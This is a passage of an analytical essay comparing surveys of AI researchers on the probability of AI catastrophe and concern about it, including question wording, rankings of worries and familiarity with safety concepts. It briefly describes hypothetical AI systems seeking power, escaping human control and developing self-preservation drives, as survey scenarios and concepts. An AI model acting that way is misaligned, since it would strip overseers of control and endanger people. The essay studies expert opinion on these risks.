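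Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. The two questions differ in more than the word "occupation". Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. People who receive the question on full automation first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Their most common answers were in computer and mathematical work, which includes their own field. Considering hard cases one at a time may lead respondents to give a later date for full automation. Some may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or estimated when society would adopt the machines, even though the question specifies feasibility.

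Outside reviewers can easily confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, cites the gap as evidence that framing matters. But it uses Müller and Bostrom's older, weaker definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. Under that definition, much of the gap would be reasonable, because automating most professions is easier than automating all of them.

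Even when the event is the same, answers depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and asks how many years until each applies. The other half get three time spans and give a probability for each. In 2023, the 50 percent chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Processing the answers adds more uncertainty, because analysts must fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls.

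The catastrophe questions don't require fitting a curve, because each respondent types a percentage and the median comes directly from those answers. But the timeline results show that trained researchers, even with a written definition in front of them, can give answers decades apart when the description of an event changes slightly. The four catastrophe wordings are much more alike than "every task" and "all occupations". They all mention human extinction and ask for a percentage, so the agreement between their results is reassuring but only a mild test of whether wording matters.

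### Asking for "1 in X"

In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues also tested question wording on college graduates who were not AI researchers. They showed some respondents examples of improbable events unrelated to AI, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way, according to Grace and colleagues, who call it an extreme example.

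Six orders of magnitude below 5 percent is 1 in 20 million, far less likely than the lightning death in the example. If machine learning researchers reacted the same way, the ESPAI median would be almost no evidence of how seriously they take the risk. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their own participants to some degree, though they think expertise and quantitative training could reduce it.

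The design changed both the examples and the answer format, so it's unclear which of them moved the estimates. The examples of rare events may remind people how small a probability can be, or the "1 in X" format may make very small numbers easier to write than they are in percent.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace responds to the objection that people who say 5 percent may mean something much smaller. Her most direct reply is that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001 percent, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. This is convincing, but it only addresses rounding.

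A researcher who had no probability in mind may decide that the event is unlikely but not absurd, then look for a number that expresses this. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 is an obvious choice. On a "1 in X" scale, after reading about the odds of a lightning strike, the same vague judgment might come out as 1 in a million. Neither answer would be a rounding error, because the researcher had no earlier figure to round. The section "How much respondents know about the arguments" covers how many respondents may be in this position.

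Grace also points to the rest of the distribution. Many respondents entered 10 percent, 50 percent or more, and it would be strange if all of them were confused and meant to enter tiny numbers. She argues that it would be equally strange if many people really believed the risk was above 10 percent but few believed it was around 5 percent. The first argument is good, but the second is weaker because opinion on a disputed subject can split into two camps. The 2022 answers had a fairly thin middle, with many at zero and many at 10 percent or more.

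The 5 percent medians depend on the low answers meaning what they appear to mean. Suppose that every answer below 10 percent really meant a probability near zero. In 2023 the true median would then have been near zero for three of the four wordings. Only the loss-of-control question, with 51 percent of answers at 10 percent or above, would have kept its median of 10 percent. In 2024 the median of the pooled direct questions would also have stayed the same, again with 51 percent of answers at 10 percent or above. The concern of respondents who gave 25 or 50 percent does not depend on how the low answers are interpreted.

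Grace also says that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. If it were common and lasting, she would expect people to lower their estimates sharply as they thought more about the subject and came across other improbable events. But respondents who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced machines give similar or somewhat higher estimates. She adds that even if the effect is real, the low answers might not be more reliable. People who have just read about lightning deaths, which have a long statistical record, may be copying the scale of the examples more than consulting their own beliefs.

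This last reply is a strong argument against the claim that researchers "really" think the risk is one in millions, but it doesn't show that they believe it is 5 percent. If no one knows which format captures a person's belief, the person may have no belief precise enough for either to capture. The replies establish that a researcher who enters 5 percent doesn't mean "practically impossible", but not that the same researcher would have written "1 in 20" if the question had asked for odds.

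AI Impacts already assigns question wordings at random, so it could test whether machine learning researchers respond to these changes as the college graduates did. It could give one group the examples, another the "1 in X" format, a third both and a fourth neither.

### A lower threshold for catastrophe

Definitions can change an estimate as much as formats can. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 AI risks, from discrimination to misaligned systems.

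For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. An outcome counted as "catastrophic", the highest level, if it involved more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Assuming organisations and governments continue as they are, the experts on average gave catastrophe a probability of at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the five risks they rated most severe.

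| Risk | Average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

These numbers resemble the ESPAI means, but a loss of 100 billion dollars is enough to count as a catastrophe here. That is why false information gets 12.8 percent, even though few people would expect it to end the human species within five years. The researchers first set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars but raised it after pilot tests, partly because estimates already put the annual damage from some AI risks above that amount.

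Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, 800 million deaths instead of one million, produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The lowest figure in the table is more than 35 times the top of that range. The threshold of 100 billion dollars is an obvious reason for much of this difference, but the definition cannot explain all of it, because different people answered and forecasters tend to give lower probabilities of extreme events than subject specialists do. Saeri and colleagues also caution that experts may have pictured different harms for the same risk, and that their anchors are not equivalent, since an irreversible authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

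Readers can't infer the views of quiet researchers from this panel. To qualify, participants needed at least two years in a role related to AI research, governance or risk, or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk, and some volunteered through a public form. The study is useful here as a warning that the word "catastrophic" is easily misunderstood. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans, then presents the Delphi panel's 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm as a less alarming estimate. The figures match, but the panel's can refer to a financial loss rather than the death of everyone. The article also turns separate estimates for 18 risks into a single 10 percent, although the panel never estimated the chance that at least one of them would happen.

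ESPAI is less exposed to this problem than the Delphi study. "Extremely bad" has no threshold, so a respondent could have counted a disaster that killed a million people. But answers to that question were lower than answers to the direct ones, which require extinction or something similarly permanent, and this suggests that not many respondents read it so loosely. "Disempowerment" is vaguer and could mean anything from enslavement by machines to a future in which people let AI systems make most of the important decisions.

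### Objections to what the questions assume

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

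The objection is accurate for the "extremely bad" question, and anyone who quotes its 5 percent should mention that the question assumes HLMI. But the assumption does not seem to cause the concern. The three direct questions do not tell respondents to assume HLMI, and in 2023 they had higher means and more answers of at least 10 percent. The comparison is imperfect because respondents might have carried the assumption over from earlier in the survey.

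Dietterich's broader complaint is that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. AI Impacts could partly check this, because about half of respondents answer questions on everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. If suggesting extinction raises people's estimates of its likelihood, those asked about it first should give higher estimates.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He described it as "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism", and complained that the scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do and when. He also thinks such vague notions distract from more urgent existing problems.

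Grace replied to the critics that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the question deserves at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She answered the suggestion of bias by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the claim that AI will drive humanity extinct. In these replies she defended the decision to ask but did not address van Erven's point about the mechanism.

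The loss-of-control version of the question names a mechanism, if only in outline, and received the highest estimates of the four versions. Vagueness therefore does not appear to have inflated the general estimate, though a detailed scenario with many steps might have produced a lower one.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance was taking actions to gain power, which is central to a well-known argument for extinction risk. That answer is compatible with a median of 5 percent for the catastrophe itself. For example, someone who gives power-seeking a 25 percent chance of occurring, and a 20 percent chance of leading to catastrophe if it does, would give catastrophe a 5 percent chance (0.25 × 0.2).

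Van Erven is right that a number covering several unspecified futures is of little use for choosing a safeguard. The ambiguity is less of a problem for learning whether quiet researchers dismiss the risk, because someone who dismisses every route to catastrophe can answer zero without knowing which one the question refers to.

### Which claims hold under every wording

In the 2023 ESPAI, the median probability given for an AI catastrophe was at least 5 percent under all four question wordings, and more than a third of respondents to each wording gave at least 10 percent. The results for every wording contradict the claim that nearly all of the surveyed researchers consider such a catastrophe impossible. Respondents to each wording also disagreed widely with one another.

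In 2023, half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance on the loss-of-control question, but only 38 percent did on the question about "extremely bad" outcomes. The medians do not show that researchers find loss of control more probable than AI catastrophe as a whole. Nor do the surveys show a 5 percent chance of extinction alone, because every version of the question also allowed for other outcomes. Forecast dates for human-level machines need the exact definition beside them, as do percentages for a "catastrophe" from other surveys.

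The claims that hold up apply to questions that ask for a percentage. It is unknown whether the median would still be 5 percent if researchers were asked for odds, and the college graduates' answers are a reason to doubt it. The doubt is greatest for the many researchers who answered 5 percent, and much smaller for the quarter of the 2024 respondents who put the probability at 25 percent or more.

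## Giving a probability compared with being worried

A researcher can give AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance and hardly ever think about it. Someone who is concerned about it may still have bigger worries, or may oppose slowing AI down. Surveys use separate questions to measure probability estimates, concern, how that concern ranks against other worries, and support for slowing AI down. People who argue about the results often treat the answer to one question as the answer to another.

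| Measurement | A question researchers have answered | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | How likely are future AI advances to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | ESPAI |
| Degree of concern | How much concern does each of eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years? | ESPAI |
| Rank among concerns | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | University College London, 2024 |
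| Favoured policy | How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | ESPAI |

Suppose a researcher who trains software to read hospital scans gives AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance overall but a 1 percent chance within thirty years, because she expects machines capable of causing it to be sixty years away. When asked what worries her most about AI, she describes a hospital that trusted a faulty model last month. She wants more safety research because she thinks there is very little of it, and she wants AI progress to continue at its current pace because better diagnosis saves lives. These answers are consistent. In ESPAI, she would be among the half of respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance, while in a survey with an open question about worries, she would be among those worried about unreliable software.

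In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found the 2023 answers hard to reconcile. He wrote that if he gave human extinction a 10 percent chance he would feel "extreme" concern, and that he does. He has a point about priorities, since a 10 percent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, and few other harms from AI come near that.

The objection doesn't apply to the hospital researcher because she thinks the danger is so far off. Many ESPAI respondents can't give that reason, since their combined 2024 forecast gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible by 2042. Someone who expects it that soon, gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance and feels little concern may not be very sure of the number, or may think that nothing they do would change the outcome. Like many smokers, they may also not worry in proportion to the expected harm.

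### What researchers name without a prompt

The best evidence on where catastrophe ranks among researchers' worries comes from a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports the first results, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers about risk.

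The UCL team identified 165,226 people who wrote the 43,325 articles posted since January 2020 in four AI sections of a large online preprint archive. It emailed a random 99,516 of them and offered no payment. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited. The sample is broader than ESPAI's because it includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study them.

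The open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. The team then revised the scheme and coded all the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for a single answer. Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper gives no measure of how often two coders agreed.

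About 126 people named existential risk, which made up 3.4 percent of answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Only 1.4 percent wrote that nothing worried them.

The 3.4 percent depends on how the coders divided the answers. They put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, with separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent) and for disempowerment (1.0 percent). Their example of a disempowerment answer, which mentions the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI grows more capable, might well meet ESPAI's definition of catastrophe. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4 percent of answers, and less if some answers fell into more than one. Even counting all three, only about one researcher in twelve named something close to a loss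 of control as their main worry.

Karanam answers the question in the essay's title with "Our survey suggests not". But the question allowed only one worry, so it couldn't detect a second or third and can't show that the other 97 percent are unconcerned. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. In the same survey, however, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. The team left AGI undefined, and a person can think it inevitable without expecting superintelligence, so these answers don't prove the opposite view, but they do make the team's conclusion hard to draw from a list of main worries.

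What people wrote also correlated with their beliefs about AGI. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Among those who did not think it inevitable, 10 percent named hype, compared with 2 percent of those who did.

### How much concern researchers report about listed scenarios

AI Impacts describes eleven scenarios and asks respondents whether each deserves "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" or "extreme concern" over the next thirty years. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 1,345 people answered this part. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio's press report. They are close to the 2023 results, so a serious reporting error is unlikely, but they are worth checking against AI Impacts' own report before quoting.

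The table shows the share of ESPAI respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme", next to the share of UCL answers in the closest category.

| Scenario | ESPAI 2023 | ESPAI 2024 | Named as main worry (UCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% | 8.8% (misinformation) |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 79% | 77% | 1.9% (manipulation) |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% | 10.6% (malicious use) |
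| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% | 69–72% | – |
| Worsening economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% | 3.8% (inequality) |
| The two scenarios closest to AI takeover | over 30% each | 46% and 43% | 3.4% (existential risk), 4.0% (alignment and control) |

In one of the takeover scenarios, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using weapons. In the other, systems that pursue the wrong goals gain a lot of power, and people have less say in what happens. Well under half of the 2024 respondents thought that either deserved substantial concern, so most were less alarmed than a mean probability of 18 percent might suggest.

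These figures don't quite measure worry either. AI Impacts asks how much concern a scenario *deserves*, and a person can believe something deserves concern without feeling any. Grace and colleagues point out that the answers can't be used to tell whether respondents rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely or because they thought it would be disastrous. Two people who both choose "extreme" concern for a takeover might give it probabilities of 1 percent and 40 percent.

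In ESPAI, AI Impacts also summarises a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". It asks how important and difficult this problem is, and how valuable it is to work on today. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called it "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field", and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. People who think a danger is serious but distant could easily answer this way, and they would be unlikely to name it in a survey that allows them only one worry.

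### Whether a list creates the concern

Some of the concern in ESPAI may come from the list of scenarios itself. A person who has never thought about AI systems with wrong goals reads a short description of them causing a catastrophe, and may feel that choosing "no concern" on the four-point scale would look careless. The 2023 results partly fit this explanation, since each of the eleven scenarios drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30 percent of respondents. If people report some concern about anything on a list, part of the 46 and 43 percent is an artefact of how the survey asked the question.

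Experiments with the public show that prompts can have this effect. SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes three online experiments by political scientists at the University of Zurich, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased people's fear of catastrophe, but participants still worried more about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. AI researchers may be harder to sway than the public, though nobody has run this experiment on them.

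The opposing explanation is that people answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. Portfolio notes, about the UCL result, that someone can think an extreme risk far from negligible while other problems dominate their everyday concerns. The numbers are consistent with this. If half of all researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10 percent probability, and one in fifteen of those ranked it above every other worry, about 3.3 percent would name it.

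The table above strongly supports this explanation. In ESPAI, 77 percent thought that manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 1.9 percent of UCL answers named manipulation. The share for inequality fell from about 70 percent to 3.8 percent. Few people would conclude that AI researchers are indifferent to political manipulation or that a questionnaire gave them the idea. The drop for takeover is no steeper, from about 45 percent to between 3 and 8 percent.

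The two surveys reached different people and their categories don't match exactly, but a similar drop appears within the UCL survey, where the same people answered both kinds of question. From a list of possible negative effects, they most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open question, 4.0 percent named privacy and 1.1 percent named training data, while 1.2 percent named security and 0.9 percent named fraud. People can therefore often choose a topic from a list but rarely mention it when they have to think of it themselves and may name only one.

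The 3 percent is therefore weak evidence that researchers lack concern about catastrophe, but good evidence that few of them consider it their top concern. The two methods agree on the second point. ESPAI respondents saw every scenario in the same format and still rated false information far above takeover. If the prompt had simply created concern, all the scenarios would have received similar ratings.

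Neither survey can show how many researchers would mention catastrophe in a longer list of their own. Interviews let people say more, but the participants are usually prominent. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews were about that possibility, so the answers were heavily prompted, and the group was hand-picked. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a researcher with one conference paper thinks about on an ordinary day.

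### What researchers want done

Most ESPAI respondents want society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The share was 49 percent in 2016, 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023, and Portfolio puts it at 72 percent in 2024. This is the clearest trend in researchers' policy views, and it began before ChatGPT. But AI Impacts defines safety research as any work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI systems. This includes making a medical program more reliable as well as preventing a takeover. In 2023 half of the respondents saw an additional example about bias, which did not change the answers. Respondents also rate priority relative to the present, so a person who thinks society now does almost nothing can ask for more without being very worried.

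AI Impacts asks survey respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affects all projects equally. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34 percent chose faster progress, 29 percent the current speed and 34 percent slower progress. A year earlier the shares were about 39, 27 and 35 percent. The assumption removes a common objection to slowing down, which is that less careful competitors would overtake whoever slowed. Even under that assumption, only a third chose slower progress, although half gave catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance.

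Respondents who gave a high probability and still chose faster progress were not necessarily reckless. They may expect AI to cure diseases or prevent other disasters, or they may doubt that five extra years would make the technology safer. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. For such people, high risk alone is no clear reason to prefer a particular speed. In the UCL survey, those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely both to want AI developed as quickly as possible and to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. These may be different people within the same group, but the pattern shows that policy preference is a poor measure of concern.

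The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 1,013 AI experts about the effects of AI for a survey it published in 2025. Portfolio reports that 56 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups still wanted more regulation. Pew's results concern policy and the balance of good and bad effects, so they can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

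The October 2026 Cybernews poll shows the same gap within one small group. Playtech reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible, and 33.3 percent somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet fewer than four in ten thought developers should slow work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If so, the difference comes from including people who wanted a complete stop. More than half is well above ESPAI's 34 percent, but the poll asked about a narrower set of systems and followed a summer of security incidents involving AI agents.

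### A survey that could separate the two explanations

AI Impacts could use its own survey to test whether giving respondents a list creates concern. The survey would open with the UCL question, before any mention of extinction, and then invite each respondent to add up to nine more worries. A researcher who is concerned about AI takeover but more worried about other things would probably write it down fourth or fifth. If 30 percent of respondents included some form of AI takeover, the UCL figure of 3.4 percent would reflect only how researchers rank their worries. If the share stayed near 5 percent, most of the concern in ESPAI would look like a response to its list.

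Half of the respondents would then rate the usual eleven scenarios. The other half would rate the same eleven plus a decoy, a scenario that sounds serious but that almost no researcher believes in, such as AI traffic systems causing a worldwide food shortage. The decoy would measure how much concern a scenario attracts just by being listed. If 35 percent said that the food shortage deserved substantial concern, the 46 and 43 percent for takeover would be very weak evidence that researchers worry about it. If only 5 percent did, most of the concern about takeover would be concern that respondents already had.

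AI Impacts could also ask a question about trade-offs, because respondents can otherwise call every scenario extremely concerning. For example, it could ask them to divide 100 points of research funding among the eleven scenarios, so that giving more to takeover leaves less for misinformation or inequality. It could also ask how confident they are in their probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where the organisers asked separately about probability, confidence and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median probability rose from 50 to 70 percent, while agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 percent. Agreement had almost no room to rise, so the comparison is limited, but anyone who had asked only about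 priorities would have missed most of the change.

Part of the work needs no new survey, because AI Impacts publishes anonymized ESPAI answers. Every respondent estimates the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and about half of the 2023 respondents also rated the eleven scenarios. An analyst could count how many people gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least 10 percent but thought both takeover scenarios deserved little or no concern. Some of them would have misuse or a more distant future in mind. But if most of the people who gave 10 percent or more had little or no concern about either takeover scenario, the medians would be poor evidence that researchers take the danger of losing control of AI seriously.

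## How much respondents know about the arguments

A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance and reports little concern may be expressing a non-attitude, an answer made up on the spot by someone with no opinion on the subject. If many respondents answered this way, a large share of quiet researchers would have no settled view.

### What a non-attitude looks like

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. His *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, and many people switched sides between interviews. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 ones. If people had been changing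 their minds gradually, the 1956 answers would have predicted the 1960 ones less well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and the rest answered almost as if tossing a coin.

The ESPAI median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but individual researchers' views may still have changed. If 1,000 people toss a coin in each of three years, about 500 will get heads each year, but only about 250 people will get the same side all three times.

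Vague questions may also make answers unstable. In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen argued that they caused much of the switching, because the same person can read them differently on different days. ESPAI's direct questions could have this problem, since a respondent may think of literal extinction one day and of a gradual loss of human influence the next.

AI Impacts could repeat Converse's test by asking the same respondents the catastrophe question several times, a few months apart. Someone who answers 5%, then 40%, then 0% probably has no view, while someone who answers 5%, 10% and 5% has at least a rough one. The existing surveys can't be used for this because AI Impacts invites a new set of authors each time.

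An analyst could run a weaker test on the published answers by checking whether the loss-of-control question raised estimates most among respondents who had thought little about the subject. Wording should sway people without a view more than people who have one. In 2023 the question raised the overall mean by 3.2 points. The two groups of these respondents would probably contain only about 450 people in total, and chance alone would ordinarily produce a gap of about 2.4 points between them, so only a large difference would be visible.

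Many pollsters use a filter, asking people whether they have thought about an issue before asking their opinion on it. AI Impacts asks respondents how much they have thought about the subject, but does not use the answer to excuse anyone from later questions. About 95 percent or more of the 2023 respondents answered each of the two types of question that mention extinction, so most of those who had hardly thought about the subject must have entered a number anyway.

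Some answers elsewhere in the survey look careless or confused. In the 2023 round, 196 of the 2,778 respondents gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues deleted those answers. They also asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, computing power or other inputs. Far more people answered 0 or 100 percent than the researchers expected, which they thought might mean that people had misunderstood the question. Entering one percentage for catastrophe is easier than answering these questions, so respondents were probably less confused about it than these answers suggest.

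### How much thought respondents report

AI Impacts asks everyone who takes its survey how much they have thought about what smarter-than-human machines would do to society. Each of the five answers comes with an example. "Very little" is for people who can't remember thinking about it, "a little" for those who have had it come up in conversation a few times, "a moderate amount" for those who read something about it now and again, "a lot" for those who have thought enough to have their own views, and "a great deal" for those with a particular interest in the topic. In 2023, 10.3 percent chose "a great deal".

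The table compares the median answers of the 2023 respondents who had thought least and most. Its first five rows come from the question that assumes HLMI, and the last comes from the direct questions.

| Outcome | "Very little" or "a little" thought | "A lot" or "a great deal" of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 15% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 15% |
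| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar | 5% | 9% |

People who had thought more and people who had thought less gave nearly the same answers. On the direct questions, the median was 9 percent for those who had thought more and 5 percent for the other group, a modest difference in a survey where the middle half of the answers usually spans about 20 points or more.

A different table in the same preprint appears to show a much larger gap. It reports that 71 percent of people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. The 71 percent cannot be right. The median answer in that group was 5 percent, so at most half of its members can have answered above 5. The two percentages also imply about 1,000 answers above 10 percent from these two groups alone, but only about 1,030 people in the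 whole sample answered 10 percent or more. That would leave almost none among the 970 or so who had thought a moderate amount. Anyone quoting the 71 percent should first recompute it from the published answers.

That table also lists 621 people who had thought little about the subject and 1,113 who had thought a lot. If these counts are sound, about 23 percent of respondents had thought little about it, 36 percent a moderate amount and 41 percent a lot or a great deal. Roughly three in five therefore did not choose an option that describes having their own views. Some of them surely have views anyway, since the descriptions are only examples, but the share without a settled view could easily be a quarter and could be half.

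These figures are an uncertain measure of how well respondents know the arguments for catastrophe. The question is about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so a researcher who has thought for years about job losses could truthfully answer "a great deal" without having read anything on extinction. Respondents also rate themselves, and two people who have thought about the topic equally may choose different answers.

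The matching medians have two possible explanations. Respondents who had thought little may already have had a rough opinion that resembled their colleagues'. Or 5 percent may be the number people choose for anything they consider unlikely but possible, whether they have thought about it or not. The other rows of the table count a little against the second explanation. People who had thought little put the most points on "on balance good" and the least on "extremely bad", just as the others did, whereas someone with no idea might have spread the 100 points evenly over the five outcomes. This suggests that they drew on a general attitude to AI, though they may never have applied it to extinction, and it is weaker than a judgment about catastrophe.

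Comparing the two groups also can't show whether thinking more about the subject changes a person's estimate. Grace and colleagues caution that people may think a lot about it because they are concerned, which would raise the high-thought group's estimates even if thinking had no effect. AI Impacts mainly uses the subgroup result to address nonresponse, arguing that the 5 percent median did not come from worried people being more likely to take the survey.

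### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how familiar respondents were with specific ideas. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. About 66 percent of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

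Respondents rated their knowledge of each idea on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four of the ideas come from AI safety:

- The *alignment problem* is the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.
- *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors.
- *Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goals are.
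- *Coherent extrapolated volition* is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

| Concept | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

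Twenty-one percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. The abstract mistakenly describes this as the share who had heard of it. Others had heard the term without knowing much about it, so the abstract makes researchers look more ignorant than they are.

Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", which is central to the argument that an AI system might seek power without anyone having designed it to. But people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Similarly, 43 percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook principle of choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data, though many of them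 must use it regularly.

Field found that the respondents least familiar with the arguments were the least concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. The more someone knew about instrumental convergence, the less likely they were to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

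Safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. They know these concepts from their work, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. If they averaged 3.5 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else averaged about 1.1, which is compatible with the published shares, the difference between the two groups alone would give a correlation of about −0.22, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers, who numbered at most ten.

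His survey and ESPAI measured different things, so his result doesn't necessarily conflict with the ESPAI medians, which were nearly the same for people who had thought a lot and people who had thought a little.

| | ESPAI 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,778 recent authors at six venues | 111 people, mainly NeurIPS authors, with some safety fellows and personal contacts |
| Familiarity | Thought given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines | Knowledge of four named safety concepts |
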